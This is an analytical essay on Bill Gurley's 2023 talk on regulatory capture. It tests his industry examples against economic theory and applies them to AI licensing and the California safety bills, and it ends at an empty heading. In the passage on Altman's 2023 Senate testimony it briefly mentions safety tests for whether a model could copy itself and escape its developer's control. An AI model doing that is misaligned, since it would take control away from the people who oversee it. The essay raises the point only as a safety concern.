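# Bill Gurley's "2,851 Miles" talk and his warning about regulatory capture of AI

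## Bill Gurley and the theory of regulatory capture

"2,851 Miles" is a talk about regulatory capture that the American venture capitalist Bill Gurley gave at the All-In Summit in September 2023. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation ends up serving the regulated industry instead of the public. Gurley argued that it is common in the United States and had already kept young companies out of several industries. He warned that the leading artificial intelligence companies were asking Washington for rules that would keep out their own competitors.

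The summit ran from 10 to 12 September in Los Angeles (iConnections, *All-In Summit 2023*) and grew out of All-In, a podcast about technology and investing. Gurley spoke for about 25 minutes and then talked with the podcast's hosts on stage. The talk's title is the distance between Silicon Valley and Washington, D.C. (Mollman (2023), *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI*, Fortune). Gurley had the audience shout "Regulation is the friend of the incumbent!" (an incumbent is a company already established in a market). He closed by saying that Silicon Valley had succeeded because it is "so f–king far away from Washington, D.C." In December 2025, he told the podcaster Tim Ferriss that the recording had five million views (transcript in Ferriss (2025)).

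Steve Blank, an entrepreneur who writes about startups, divided the talk into a long complaint about what regulatory capture does to innovation and a shorter warning about premature regulation of AI (*Even the Smartest VCs Sometimes Get it Wrong*, 2023). The complaint drew on telecommunications, electronic health records and Covid tests. According to TubeGraph, an automated summary of the recording, Gurley also gave a simple account of how capture works. Captured rules limit entry to a market or protect prices in it, and companies obtain them through money, time spent around officials, and the revolving door, the movement of people between jobs in an industry and jobs regulating it. As a remedy, Gurley pressed in the discussion afterwards for "massive transparency" about political donations, with each one disclosed as soon as it is received.

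### An investor's view of regulation

Gurley came to regulatory capture from valuing companies. According to a biography from the McCombs School of Business at the University of Texas, he worked as an engineer at Compaq and then spent four years as a technology analyst, during which he worked on Amazon's stock market listing. An analyst has to ask what stops competitors from reducing a company's profits. Gurley still tells anyone in business to read the first three chapters of Michael Porter's *Competitive Strategy*, a 1980 textbook that opens with the forces shaping competition in an industry. These forces include barriers to entry, the costs or rules that a new company must overcome before it can compete. Porter counts government policy as one such barrier.

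As a partner at the venture firm Benchmark, Gurley backed companies including Uber, Zillow, Grubhub and OpenTable. He also sat on Uber's board while the company was fighting taxi regulators in city after city. He had stepped back from Benchmark by May 2023, when *From his new home in Austin, legendary VC Bill Gurley opens up* (Mathews, 2023) profiled him, and he no longer makes new venture investments. From 2024 until late 2025 he co-hosted the podcast BG2 with the investor Brad Gerstner. Its first episode, transcribed in *Letter #151* (A Letter Day, 2024), discussed the funding of AI companies and the power of open source.

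Gurley told Ferriss that he would like to start a policy institute next, with regulatory capture among its subjects. One idea, from a professor, is a database that would score countries by how captured they are and identify the practices of the least captured.

Before he turned to AI, Gurley wrote about health care and online marketplaces on his blog, Above the Crowd. The subtitle of one post credits marketplaces with unlocking economic wealth. In a 2011 post on platform competition, "The Freight Train That Is Android", he argued that Google was giving away its phone operating system to protect its search business, and that companies trying to sell such software would struggle to compete with a free product. That argument complicates the slogan of the talk, because it implies that an incumbent can shut out rivals without a regulator's help. In the 2025 interview, Gurley wondered whether the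 enormous profits of the largest American technology companies are themselves a form of market failure, so he does not defend markets regardless of how they turn out.

Gurley has a financial interest in the argument. Venture firms buy stakes in young companies, most of which fail, as he told Ferriss in *The Tim Ferriss Show Transcripts*. The returns come from the few that break into a market and grow very large. A rule that keeps newcomers out therefore threatens the investments that make up for the losses, and Mollman noted that venture capitalists might gain if AI startups found it easier to challenge the leaders. A partner who stops making new investments normally keeps a share of the profits from earlier funds, so retirement does not remove the interest. But it has become more mixed, because Uber is now an incumbent and in December 2025 Gurley still sat on the board of Zillow, another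 incumbent. His financial interest is a reason to check his examples against other people's records, but it does not make his argument wrong.

### Stigler's theory

The argument rests on the work of George Stigler, a University of Chicago economist who won the Nobel prize in 1982. Stigler and Claire Friedland had studied the regulation of electric utilities and found no evidence that it lowered prices for consumers, according to ProMarket (2022), the publication of the university's Stigler Center. In 1971 Stigler published "The Theory of Economic Regulation", his explanation of why such regulation exists if it does little for the public.

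He treated regulation as a product that politicians supply and industries buy. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, lay out the steps. The state has one resource that no company shares, the power to coerce. An industry can try to turn that power to its own use in four ways:

- a direct subsidy;
- control over the entry of new competitors;
- rules that hold back substitutes for its product, or favour goods that sell alongside it;
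- fixed prices.

Stigler thought an industry's first choice was usually not a subsidy, because every new entrant can claim a share of it. Control of entry is worth more to the industry, and it also makes high prices last, because prices above the competitive level otherwise attract newcomers who undercut them. A law can limit entry without banning anybody. If it exempts existing companies from a new requirement, it raises the relative costs of everyone who arrives later.

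Elected politicians may agree to this because the companies that gain have more reason to lobby, and can organise more easily, than the voters who lose. Suppose a rule adds one dollar a year to the bills of 100 million households and passes the whole sum to five companies. Each company gains $20 million a year and can sensibly spend several million on lobbyists to keep the rule. Each household loses a dollar, which is less than the value of the time it would take to discover that the rule exists. Even households that know about the rule would rather leave it to others to campaign against it, since they would benefit from a campaign whether or not they joined, a problem the economist Mancur Olson analysed in 1965. Five companies can overcome this problem much more easily. They can then offer a politician campaign contributions, fundraising and jobs for party members, while the public barely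 notices the vote.

Gurley's complaints about Congress fit this part of the theory closely. Ferriss reminded him of a story he had told earlier about being asked to raise $100,000 in donations in return for a meeting with a member of Congress. Gurley also objects that legislators who join a committee start raising money nationwide from the businesses it oversees.

In the talk, Gurley quoted Stigler's most famous sentence, that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit, but Stigler qualified this claim. Just before it, in the passage that Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day* (2018) reproduces, he wrote that an industry may also have regulation "thrust upon it". Elsewhere in his article, he wrote that large industries do not always get what they want and small companies can sometimes do better in politics than in the market.

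Gurley told Ferriss that however well-intentioned a policy is, it ends up helping the incumbent more than restricting it, and that he thinks this happens most of the time. Stigler's theory is about regulation that an industry obtains for itself, while Gurley's claim also covers regulation that no company sought. An annual audit costing $1 million takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company with $1 billion in sales, but half the revenue of a company with $2 million. The audit gives the incumbent an advantage over the smaller company even if the incumbent opposed it. This effect is real and a good reason to exempt small companies, but it is a different complaint from capture and calls for different evidence.

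The evidence in the 1971 article was thin in any case. Stigler compared American states' limits on truck size and weight in the 1930s and found tighter limits where railway hauls were short and trucks competed with trains most directly. He read this as the railways' influence. Carrigan and Coglianese, following later work by the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter, point out that states with long hauls may have been more sparsely populated, and that heavy trucks are less dangerous on emptier roads. Stigler also examined the licensing of occupations such as dentists, architects and embalmers. Larger occupations tended to get licensing laws earlier, which could reflect their political strength or a greater need to protect their many customers. Stigler himself called those results "not robust".

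Events then went against the strong reading of the theory. Within about a decade the United States had deregulated airlines, trucking, natural gas and much of telecommunications, removing the kind of entry barrier that Stigler thought industries acquire and keep. Over roughly the same period Congress passed environmental and consumer laws that business opposed. In 1976 Sam Peltzman, another economist in the Stigler tradition, reworked the theory so that regulators weigh consumers' demands as well as industry's and seldom give either side everything. Peltzman's version is easier to defend, but it gives much less support to a slogan because the balance has to be worked out industry by industry.

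### What it takes to show capture

The older view, which Stigler set out to displace, is that governments regulate to correct market failures, such as pollution that a factory does not pay for or a patient's inability to judge the purity of a pill. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* traces this public interest theory to the economist A. C. Pigou. It also describes a more recent version from Andrei Shleifer, who sees the growth of regulatory agencies in the twentieth century as an efficient way to control business. Stigler assumed, without establishing it, that the public's interests conflict with those of industry, but his theory and the public interest theory can both be true because a rule can protect the public and suit the largest companies at the same time.

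Carpenter and David Moss of Harvard Business School tried to make this dispute one that evidence could settle. In their introduction to *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a volume of studies, Carpenter and Moss (2014) complained that observers blame capture for almost any regulatory failure, and that "plausibility" is far from proof. By their definition, which appears in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, regulation is captured when an industry intentionally and repeatedly directs it away from the public interest and toward the industry's own. Anyone alleging capture therefore has to say what the public interest was in that case, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry both wanted and caused the move.

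Some well-known evidence fails this test. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission would satisfy the popular demand for supervision and would come to share the railways' views. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it records what one interested party expected and doesn't show what the commission went on to do.

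A second example is closer to Gurley's slogan. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi observed that large companies that had already met the federal limits on cotton dust no longer pushed to change them. He inferred that they valued the cost of compliance as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule can also survive because of inertia, the many points at which American institutions can block change, or public support, so an incumbent's contentment with a rule does not show that the incumbent brought it about.

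The test is so strict that it will leave some real capture unproved, because companies seldom write down an intention to exclude competitors. It also depends on what the public interest is, which people disagree about. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that the purpose written into a statute can serve as the measure. This works fairly well for an agency applying an existing law, but badly when companies are lobbying over a law that Congress has not yet written, as they were with AI when Gurley spoke.

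Moss and Carpenter distinguish weak capture, where industry influence makes regulation less useful to the public than it could be but still better than nothing, from strong capture, where regulation does the public net harm. For example, a safety rule might be worth $10 billion a year to the public without lobbying. If lobbying cuts that value to $6 billion, the capture is weak, and repealing the rule would lose the remaining $6 billion. If lobbying produces a rule that costs the public $2 billion more than it returns, the capture is strong, and the public would be better off with no rule. Moss and Carpenter think that most regulation, perhaps all of it, is weakly captured, and suspect that strong capture is far less common.

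Weak capture would be enough to justify Gurley's call for transparency about donations, but only strong capture would justify keeping Washington 2,851 miles away. He did claim strong capture. According to TubeGraph's summary of the talk, he said that most of the cases he had studied ended in a net loss for society.

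## The industries Gurley used as evidence, and what the record shows

Gurley supported that claim mainly with four cases: city Wi-Fi, the Telecommunications Act of 1996, electronic health records and rapid Covid tests. He also cited a 1999 study by the bank Morgan Stanley. According to TubeGraph's summary, the study found that landmark regulation tends to raise returns for the largest companies in the industry it targets. This is the closest the talk comes to systematic evidence. But higher returns show only that investors gained, and the public may have gained too. The study also dates from near the peak of a bubble in telecom shares, several of which lost nearly all their value over the next three years.

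### City Wi-Fi in Philadelphia

Tropos Networks, Gurley's fourth venture investment, made equipment for mesh Wi-Fi, in which small radios on street lights pass data to one another until it reaches a wired connection. A city therefore doesn't have to run a cable to each radio. Gurley told the summit that "hundreds of mayors" wanted to use the equipment to offer free Wi-Fi downtown. Mollman reports that, in Philadelphia's case, Gurley blamed Verizon and Comcast, whose lobbyists pushed bills through the Pennsylvania legislature to protect the two companies from such competition. AT&T joined the effort, and by Gurley's count more than 22 states outlawed municipal broadband within two years.

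The Pennsylvania law, which Governor Ed Rendell signed in late 2004, fits Stigler's theory well. It barred cities from selling broadband unless the local telephone company had first declined to offer a comparable service. Established companies lobbied for this limit on entry and got it. But the law did not stop Philadelphia, because Verizon agreed to let the city go ahead and the restriction applied only to services that a city charged for. The internet provider EarthLink then built the network at its own expense, with Tropos equipment, and planned to recover the cost from subscribers.

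EarthLink gave up on its Philadelphia Wi-Fi network in 2008, with about 6,000 subscribers in a city of roughly 1.5 million people. Signals from the radios on street lights reached poorly into homes, the network needed many more radios than EarthLink had planned, and telephone and cable companies were selling home broadband cheaply. EarthLink's plan for San Francisco had collapsed the year before, although California had no law like Pennsylvania's. Problems with the technology and the business model did more to end city Wi-Fi than the lobbying in Pennsylvania did.

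A better example of the harm is Tennessee, where state law kept Chattanooga's city-owned electric company from extending its successful fibre network to neighbouring areas that wanted it. Most of the state laws restrict municipal broadband without banning it outright. Washington repealed its restrictions in 2021, and Colorado did so in 2023.

The telephone and cable companies could also argue that cities competed unfairly, because a city controls the streets and poles that private networks need and can cover its losses with taxes. On the group blog Chicago Boyz, one participant in a discussion of the talk found it odd that Gurley was surprised when companies objected to a free, city-backed rival. The objection is weaker in Philadelphia, where EarthLink covered the cost instead of taxpayers.

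### The Telecommunications Act of 1996

Congress presented the 1996 act as a way to increase competition and speed up new technology, but Gurley argued that it did the reverse. He said that the four largest companies' share of the market rose from 48% to 85% in about five years, and that telecom equipment fell from 15% of all venture investment to less than 1% within ten years. Summify's *All-In Summit*, another automated summary of the recording, gives the same figures.

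The act was a bargain between parts of the industry. Local telephone monopolies had to lease pieces of their networks to newcomers at regulated prices. In return, they could sell long-distance service once their local markets were open. The local companies fought the leasing rules in court until 2004, when a federal appeals court threw out the most important ones. The incumbents defeated much of the law's purpose by weakening a regulation that helped their competitors. This doesn't fit the slogan well, because it was the newcomers who depended on the regulator.

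National market share is also a poor measure of the choices a customer has. Bell Atlantic and NYNEX, which merged in 1997, ran local telephone service in different states. The merger made the industry more concentrated, but hardly any household had been able to choose between the two. It mainly reduced potential competition, because the act allowed regional companies to enter one another's territory. Several of them merged instead.

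The telecom bubble is another strong explanation for the collapse in venture funding. After 1996 investors poured money into new carriers, which borrowed heavily and laid far more fibre than anyone needed. Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002, the surviving carriers cut their spending, and equipment startups lost their customers. Venture investment in telecom equipment boomed for four years after the act and fell only when the bubble burst, which supports this explanation. The act is partly to blame because it encouraged the new carriers whose borrowing fed the bubble, but a law that brings in too many competitors is not a barrier to entry. Gurley's argument about the aftermath is stronger. The mergers left a handful of very large buyers, and a startup that cannot sell to any of them has almost no market.

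### Epic and the subsidies for health records

Gurley gave the case of Epic Systems a ten in what he called the "Olympic regulatory capture competition". Epic, a private company in Wisconsin, is the largest seller of patient-record software to American hospitals. Gurley had studied health care as an investor. He wrote on his blog that this work had turned up a large investment theme (Gurley, 2017), and he debated his findings on Ezra Klein's podcast.

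The economic stimulus law of 2009 contained the HITECH Act, which paid doctors and hospitals to adopt electronic records. This Week Health's *Bill Gurley discusses 'Regulatory Capture' and Epic's dominance in healthcare* (2023) gives Gurley's figures as $44,000 per doctor for buying software and another $17,000 for using it. To qualify, recipients had to make "meaningful use" of software with features that a federal office specified. Gurley suspects that the office modelled its list of required features on Epic's product. He pointed out that Epic's chief executive, Judith Faulkner, sat on the government's health technology council and was a major donor to President Obama.

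The feature list could keep startups out even if nobody intended it to. A startup usually enters a market with a simple, cheap product that does one or two things well. If, for example, that product costs a doctor $5,000 and software with every required feature costs $30,000, a doctor who buys the full product and collects $44,000 ends up $14,000 ahead. Buying the simple product would leave the doctor $5,000 behind, and even if it were free, the doctor would still do better financially with the full one.

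Other parts of Gurley's account fit the record less well. The $44,000 was the most Medicare would pay a doctor over five years, and it was for demonstrating meaningful use, not for making a purchase. Congress reserved one seat on the council for a technology vendor and had the Government Accountability Office, a congressional agency, fill it, so Faulkner's donations to Obama do not readily explain her appointment.

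Gurley also said that the Justice Department enforced the feature list with record fines on Epic's smaller competitors. TubeGraph lists two of the fines as $57 million and $145 million, which match settlements with Greenway Health in 2019 and Practice Fusion in 2020. The government accused Greenway of cheating on the test that certified its software. Practice Fusion admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid manufacturer to add prompts to its software that encouraged doctors to prescribe opioids. Because these cases concerned fraud and kickbacks, they are poor evidence that regulators were protecting Epic.

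The subsidies did achieve their main aim. Fewer than 10% of hospitals had electronic records before 2008. By 2019, 96% of hospitals and 86% of office-based doctors used them. Some of that growth would have come anyway, but even critics of the programme gave the subsidies some credit. Brett Meeks, a panellist at an event that Brookings (2016) transcribed, said the programme was not working very well overall, though he thought its first stage had been very good at getting doctors and hospitals to adopt the software. He objected to the second and third stages, which added requirements.

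The money also helped entrench vendors whose systems exchanged data badly. By 2019 Epic and one rival, Cerner, served more than half of American hospitals, and vendors could profit from making records hard to move. But Epic did not control its regulator. In 2020 the same federal office issued rules to make records easier to share, although Epic publicly opposed them. The record is consistent with weak capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, but it does not support a ten.

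### Rapid Covid tests

Gurley argued that the antigen tests people used at home during the pandemic, which rely on a technique he dated to 1943, should have been a cheap commodity. Germany evaluated tests from 122 vendors and accepted 96 of them, and a pack of five sold there for €3.75, or €0.75 a test. He counted three main suppliers in the United States: Abbott, Quidel and Becton Dickinson. Timothy Stenzel, the official in charge of approvals at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had spent four years at Abbott. The record of an FDA advisory meeting confirms that Stenzel was an office director at the agency.

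The size of the price gap is uncertain. TubeGraph reports that Gurley put American prices at six times British ones, but the figures in Summify work out to about $1.55 a test in Britain and $3.43 in the United States, a little over twice as much. The British government bought tests cheaply in very large numbers and sent them to people's homes, so part of any gap reflects bulk buying.

The FDA was slow to approve rapid tests, and the delay did harm. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Michael Mina*, an interview with an epidemiologist who campaigned for the tests, opens by arguing that manufacturers could make hundreds of millions quickly and fairly cheaply, and that the tests accurately detected whether a person was contagious. The FDA instead judged them on whether they could diagnose an infection in an individual patient, which laboratory tests do better. The agency also had reason to be cautious, because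 in spring 2020 it had let antibody tests onto the market without review, many proved unreliable, and it had to tighten the rules within weeks. Stenzel's old job is a reason to look for favouritism toward Abbott, but it does not show that there was any. The FDA's strict standard and fear of repeating the antibody-test mistake could explain why the US approved so few rapid tests.

In Germany, 26 of the 122 tests failed, more than one in five. All 26 already carried the mark that allowed them to be sold in Europe, which manufacturers could apply on their own authority. The Paul Ehrlich Institute, a federal agency, evaluated the tests on a common set of samples and required them to detect at least 75% of those with a high level of virus. Shoppers had no way to do this themselves. Germany got low prices and a wide choice with a competent regulator, which makes it a counterexample to the idea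 that regulation is the friend of the incumbent.

A participant at Chicago Boyz asked why capture had happened in the American test market and not in the German one. Part of the reason may be when each country evaluated the tests. Germany checked tests that were already on sale, so they stayed available during a slow evaluation. The FDA had to approve a test before it could be sold, so every week of delay protected the companies already approved. The American system would help incumbents even if every official were honest, and a government can change it and still evaluate tests.

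### Banks and doctors' hospitals

Gurley also cites the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law that followed the financial crisis. In the talk he said the number of new American banks fell almost to zero after the law passed. He told Ferriss that it led to consolidation and ended free checking accounts, which hurt the poorest customers most.

New banks did almost disappear, but the decline began before Obama signed Dodd-Frank in July 2010. Interest rates close to zero reduced the profit on ordinary lending, and anyone who wanted a bank could buy a failing one cheaply. Dodd-Frank's compliance costs then probably made things worse for small banks.

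The complaint about free checking traces back to a provision that the big banks had fought. It capped the fees that banks with more than $10 billion in assets could charge shops for debit card payments, and some of those banks recovered the lost income from account holders. Large retailers had lobbied for the cap, so if any industry captured the rule, it was retailing. The rule hurt the largest banks, which are the incumbents in Gurley's story.

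Gurley gave a stronger example later in the same conversation, when he complained that the government had told doctors they could no longer run hospitals. The 2010 health care law actually stopped new doctor-owned hospitals from billing Medicare for patients their owners had referred, and limited the growth of existing ones. Hospital associations lobbied for the restriction, which protects their members from the people best placed to open a competing hospital. They argued that doctor-owners send themselves the healthier and better-insured patients and leave the rest to general hospitals. That concern is legitimate, but rules on referrals could address it without blocking new doctor-owned hospitals. The barrier in this example matches what the incumbents wanted more closely than in any of Gurley's others.

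### Cases chosen for failure

A reader of Not Boring, investor Packy McCormick's newsletter, objected that Gurley had concluded from a few egregious examples that all of Washington is bad. The reader wrote that the talk mentioned no successful regulation and that the economist Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, had to correct Gurley on that point.

The objection is right that Gurley's examples cannot show how often regulation is captured. If incumbents had captured 20 of every 100 regulations, a speaker could still fill 25 minutes with bad ones, and the talk would sound the same as if they had captured 80. To measure the frequency, a researcher would have to choose the rules before knowing how they turned out. Gurley can fairly reply that a few clear cases are enough to show that capture happens and how it works, and that an investor or a legislator needs to recognise the pattern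 even if it is uncommon. That reply justifies a warning, but it does not support his belief that regulation helps incumbents most of the time.

McCormick conceded in his reply that he should have taken more care over the nuance, and wrote that he did not think distance from Washington was good for Silicon Valley. He thought the technology industry would have to work with the government and replace the incumbents there. Other readers pointed out that public money had paid for much of the internet's early technology.

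Some at Chicago Boyz criticised Gurley from the opposite direction. One participant argued that city Wi-Fi, health records and Covid tests all began with the government entering a market, and that companies naturally try to influence a government that affects their business. In this view, intervention predictably leads to capture, and Gurley's account was incomplete because he attacked only the lobbyists. But intervention does not always lead to the result Gurley criticises. Germany's government also intervened in the market for Covid tests, and he holds up the outcome there as a model.

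### A Washington strategy for startups

Steve Blank's criticism is that founders who keep away from Washington leave regulated markets to competitors who don't. The government, he writes, already controls how products enter those markets, what features they need and sometimes what they cost. He tells startups to plan for lobbying from the first day, map which officials, companies and interest groups influence one another, look up politicians' donors, and choose investors who have worked in regulated markets over "those who hope it stays away".

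Blank's examples include Airbnb, Tesla, SpaceX and Uber. Uber also shows how a newcomer can mobilise scattered consumers, who seldom organise themselves. When New York's mayor proposed to cap its growth in 2015, the company used its app to urge customers to write to the city, and the city shelved the plan. Uber could reach those customers because it had entered the market before asking permission, and it had a great deal of investors' money to pay for the fight. A startup that needs approval before its first sale cannot do the same. Blank's advice is sound for a company with funds, but the cost of following it is one of the barriers Gurley complains about.

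Blank and Gurley largely agree about regulatory capture. Blank writes that it strangles innovation "in its crib", and he includes technology companies among the culprits, such as Intuit, a tax software company that he says mastered the practice. By his figures, large technology companies spent $124 million on lobbying and campaign contributions in the 2020 election and had 333 registered lobbyists, so the industry was already more involved in Washington than the talk's title suggests. He also shares Gurley's suspicion about AI. In 1921 AT&T persuaded the government that telephone service was a natural monopoly, and it kept that position for 63 years. Blank suggests that the leading AI companies went to Congress for a similar reason, to lock in their lead.

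### Gurley's remedies

Gurley's main remedy is to disclose donations immediately. He wanted the law to require what OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics, does voluntarily. He told Ferriss that donations should be on the blockchain, a shared public ledger. American law already requires campaigns to name anyone who gives more than $200, but the reports can arrive weeks or months later. TubeGraph's account adds that he also wanted meetings made public, which would be a larger change. Gurley described a congressman who expected cheques for $5,000 from ten to twelve people before a meeting. Public filings would list the cheques but would not connect them to the meeting.

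Faster disclosure would have made little difference to the main cases. Newspapers covered the Pennsylvania bill while Rendell was deciding whether to sign it, and Faulkner's donations were public, so critics could cite them. Disclosure helps when voters or reporters are ready to act on it, and Stigler's theory predicts that most voters will not find doing so worth their time.

Gurley also called the revolving door a massive problem, particularly when senators leave office to earn millions as lobbyists. Under federal law, former senators must wait two years before lobbying Congress, and former House members must wait one. A longer wait would reduce what a company can offer a serving politician. Stenzel moved in the other direction, from industry to government. A ban on such moves would deprive the FDA of people who know how companies make tests, so a rule against handling a former employer's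 applications would suit cases like his better. Gurley favours overturning *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that freed companies to spend on elections, and suggested to Ferriss that Congress could restrict committee members' national fundraising. He acknowledged at the summit that legislators would have to vote against their own interests.

Gurley plans to start a policy institute called P3, for purpose, progress and prosperity. He intends it to give grants to professors with new ideas instead of lobbying state by state. His model is the recent change in attitudes to nuclear power, which he credits to many people making the same case in public. One possible project is a database that scores countries on regulatory capture, and he hopes the United States would copy those that perform best.

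Such an index would have to define the public interest in each country, which is disputed, and a low score might not bring the prosperity Gurley expects. Ferriss reminded Gurley that two years earlier he had been optimistic about Britain, partly because he saw less regulatory capture there. Gurley replied that the writer Matt Ridley, who lives in Britain, would call that dead wrong, and accepted that he had misjudged it.

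## From capture in other industries to AI licensing and safety laws

In his warning about AI, Gurley applied the pattern he saw in those industries to rules that Congress had not yet written. The leading AI companies ask the government for safety rules. Complying with the rules costs roughly the same whatever a company's size, so it burdens new entrants most and protects the companies that asked for the rules.

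Suppose a law requires tests, paperwork and an outside audit that together cost $2 million a year. That is 0.002% of revenue for a lab with $100 billion in sales, and 20% for a startup with $10 million. If the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, the startup pays nothing, and the smallest company that has to comply spends only 0.4% of its revenue.

An exemption based on revenue can spare small companies the cost of compliance, but other designs can still hurt newcomers. If the law exempts models below a certain level of capability, a newcomer loses the exemption just as its models become good enough to threaten the leaders. If the law also requires permission before release, the newcomer has to wait for it. A startup that spends $20 million a month would spend $60 million during a three-month review, while an established lab could keep selling its existing models.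 Gurley's argument is therefore much stronger against licensing than against a duty to publish safety plans.

### Altman's licensing proposal

In May 2023, four months before Gurley's talk, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency license AI projects above a certain level of capability, with the power to take a licence away. He also called for audits by independent experts and for safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control. Licensing is the control of entry that Stigler thought industries value most, so Gurley had reason to be suspicious. But Altman also said that the rules should apply to companies like OpenAI and Google and should not slow down smaller ones.

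Two years later Altman opposed the central part of his own proposal, telling the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before the release of powerful models would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. If he had wanted licensing as a barrier to entry, he should have wanted it more by then, because OpenAI had a much larger business to protect. He may have proposed licensing in 2023 because he expected regulation anyway and hoped to shape it, then dropped the idea once the Trump administration made regulation unlikely. That would also be self-interested, but it would suggest that OpenAI wanted light rules rather than a barrier to entry.

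Other critics made Gurley's accusation on different grounds. In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen borrowed an economist's story about Prohibition, in which Baptists supported the ban on alcohol out of conviction and bootleggers supported it because they profited from illegal sales. Andreessen compared the bootleggers to AI executives who wanted a government-protected cartel. He also rejected the idea that AI might decide to kill people, arguing that software has no desires. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the AI research group Google Brain, said in October 2023 that some large companies were stirring up fear of extinction to avoid competing with open source, and that licensing would crush innovation.

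Andreessen's case depends heavily on AI being harmless, and Ng's depends on the damage licensing would do. Gurley argues from what happened in other industries, so his argument can hold even if AI is dangerous, but only to the extent that AI companies behave as telephone companies and health software vendors did.

### Who fought the California bills

If the leading labs want safety rules as a barrier, we would expect them to support bills that impose them. California's SB 1047 tested this in 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. If compliance had cost $2 million, that would have added at most 2% to the cost of training such a model, a weak barrier to anyone who could afford to train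 one.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's venture firm opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, including the removal of a proposed state agency for frontier models, the most capable models of their time. After legislators made many of those changes, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also built frontier models, supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Most of the incumbents had opposed a bill that, by Gurley's argument, they should have welcomed. OpenAI said such rules should come from the federal government. This might mean it preferred a national barrier, but Altman's testimony the next year makes that less likely.

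A weaker bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. Its strictest requirements apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic endorsed the bill, technology trade groups opposed it, and OpenAI urged Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead.

Anthropic's support best fits the suspicion of self-interest, although SB 53 puts its main costs on Anthropic and its large rivals. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on an interview in which a former congressional staffer offered a motive that fits those costs better. A large company may want the law to require what it already does, because its competitors then have to spend money to catch up. Such a law helps one incumbent against the others and can do so without affecting startups.

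The companies' positions on preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws, also count against Gurley's prediction. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to relieve AI developers of state rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Several large technology companies supported a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI that Congress then considered. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, criticised the ban in a newspaper article, arguing that AI was advancing "too head-spinningly fast", as Fortune (2025) reported. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

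Gurley's reasoning about fixed costs supports a single national standard, since a small company can follow one law more easily than fifty. Anthropic also favoured a national standard, according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). But the ten-year ban would have overridden state laws without replacing them with a national standard, so the companies that supported it were asking for fewer rules.

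Accusations of capture have themselves become a lobbying tool. In October 2025 David Sacks, a co-host of All-In who was then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some companies that make such charges, because the charges seem self-serving. They cite Andreessen's essay as one example.

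### Capture that weakens rules

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in early 2024, asking what AI companies wanted from policy and how they tried to get it. Most interviewees worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition. One thought AI developers were not yet trying to build regulatory barriers because they had not turned their products into successful businesses. Another said such barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

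The first of those reasons is out of date. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue by August 2026. The second reason still applies to the cost of an audit, but not to a long wait for approval.

The interviewees thought companies' main method was to influence what officials discuss, a method that came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. For example, companies tell officials that regulation would make the United States lose an AI race with China. Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy was already captured. The study was small and excluded people who worked for the developers at the time, so it is better evidence of what informed outsiders feared than of what the companies intended.

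In one of its examples, a newcomer used the revolving door to weaken a rule, which reverses the roles in Gurley's story. Cédric O, a former senior French official, co-founded the AI startup Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the European Union's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Abeba Birhane and colleagues coded 100 news articles by hand, found 249 instances of capture and sorted them into 27 mechanisms. Yokota (2026) summarises the study in *From 'Merchants of Doubt' to 'Captors of Regulation'*. Ten of the mechanisms concern public debate and research, such as hyping a technology, paying for studies and playing down harms. Others include lobbying, the revolving door and ignoring existing laws. None of the 27 is specifically about seeking tougher rules to keep out rivals, though lobbying or setting technical standards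 could serve that purpose. In one mechanism, large companies recruit small ones to oppose regulation.

The 249 instances show the variety of methods but not how often companies succeed, because articles about capture leave out the policies that industry failed to change. The list is also broader than Carpenter and Moss's definition, since it includes hyping a product and breaking a law, which a company can do without moving any policy away from the public interest.

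Up to the end of 2025, the leading companies did more to weaken or block AI rules than to obtain them. This can still be what Carpenter calls corrosive capture, in which an industry weakens regulation below what the public interest requires. A legislator trying to prevent that kind of capture would do almost the opposite of what Gurley's slogan implies, because opposing every rule would give the incumbents what they want.

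A central AI regulator might also serve incumbents outside the AI industry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the interests of universities, health care, lawyers and other established groups. Hospitals or law firms could press the regulator to restrict AI services that compete with theirs. This risk is closer to Gurley's original cases than that of OpenAI using an audit requirement against a small startup.

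### Amodei's plan and Gurley's reply

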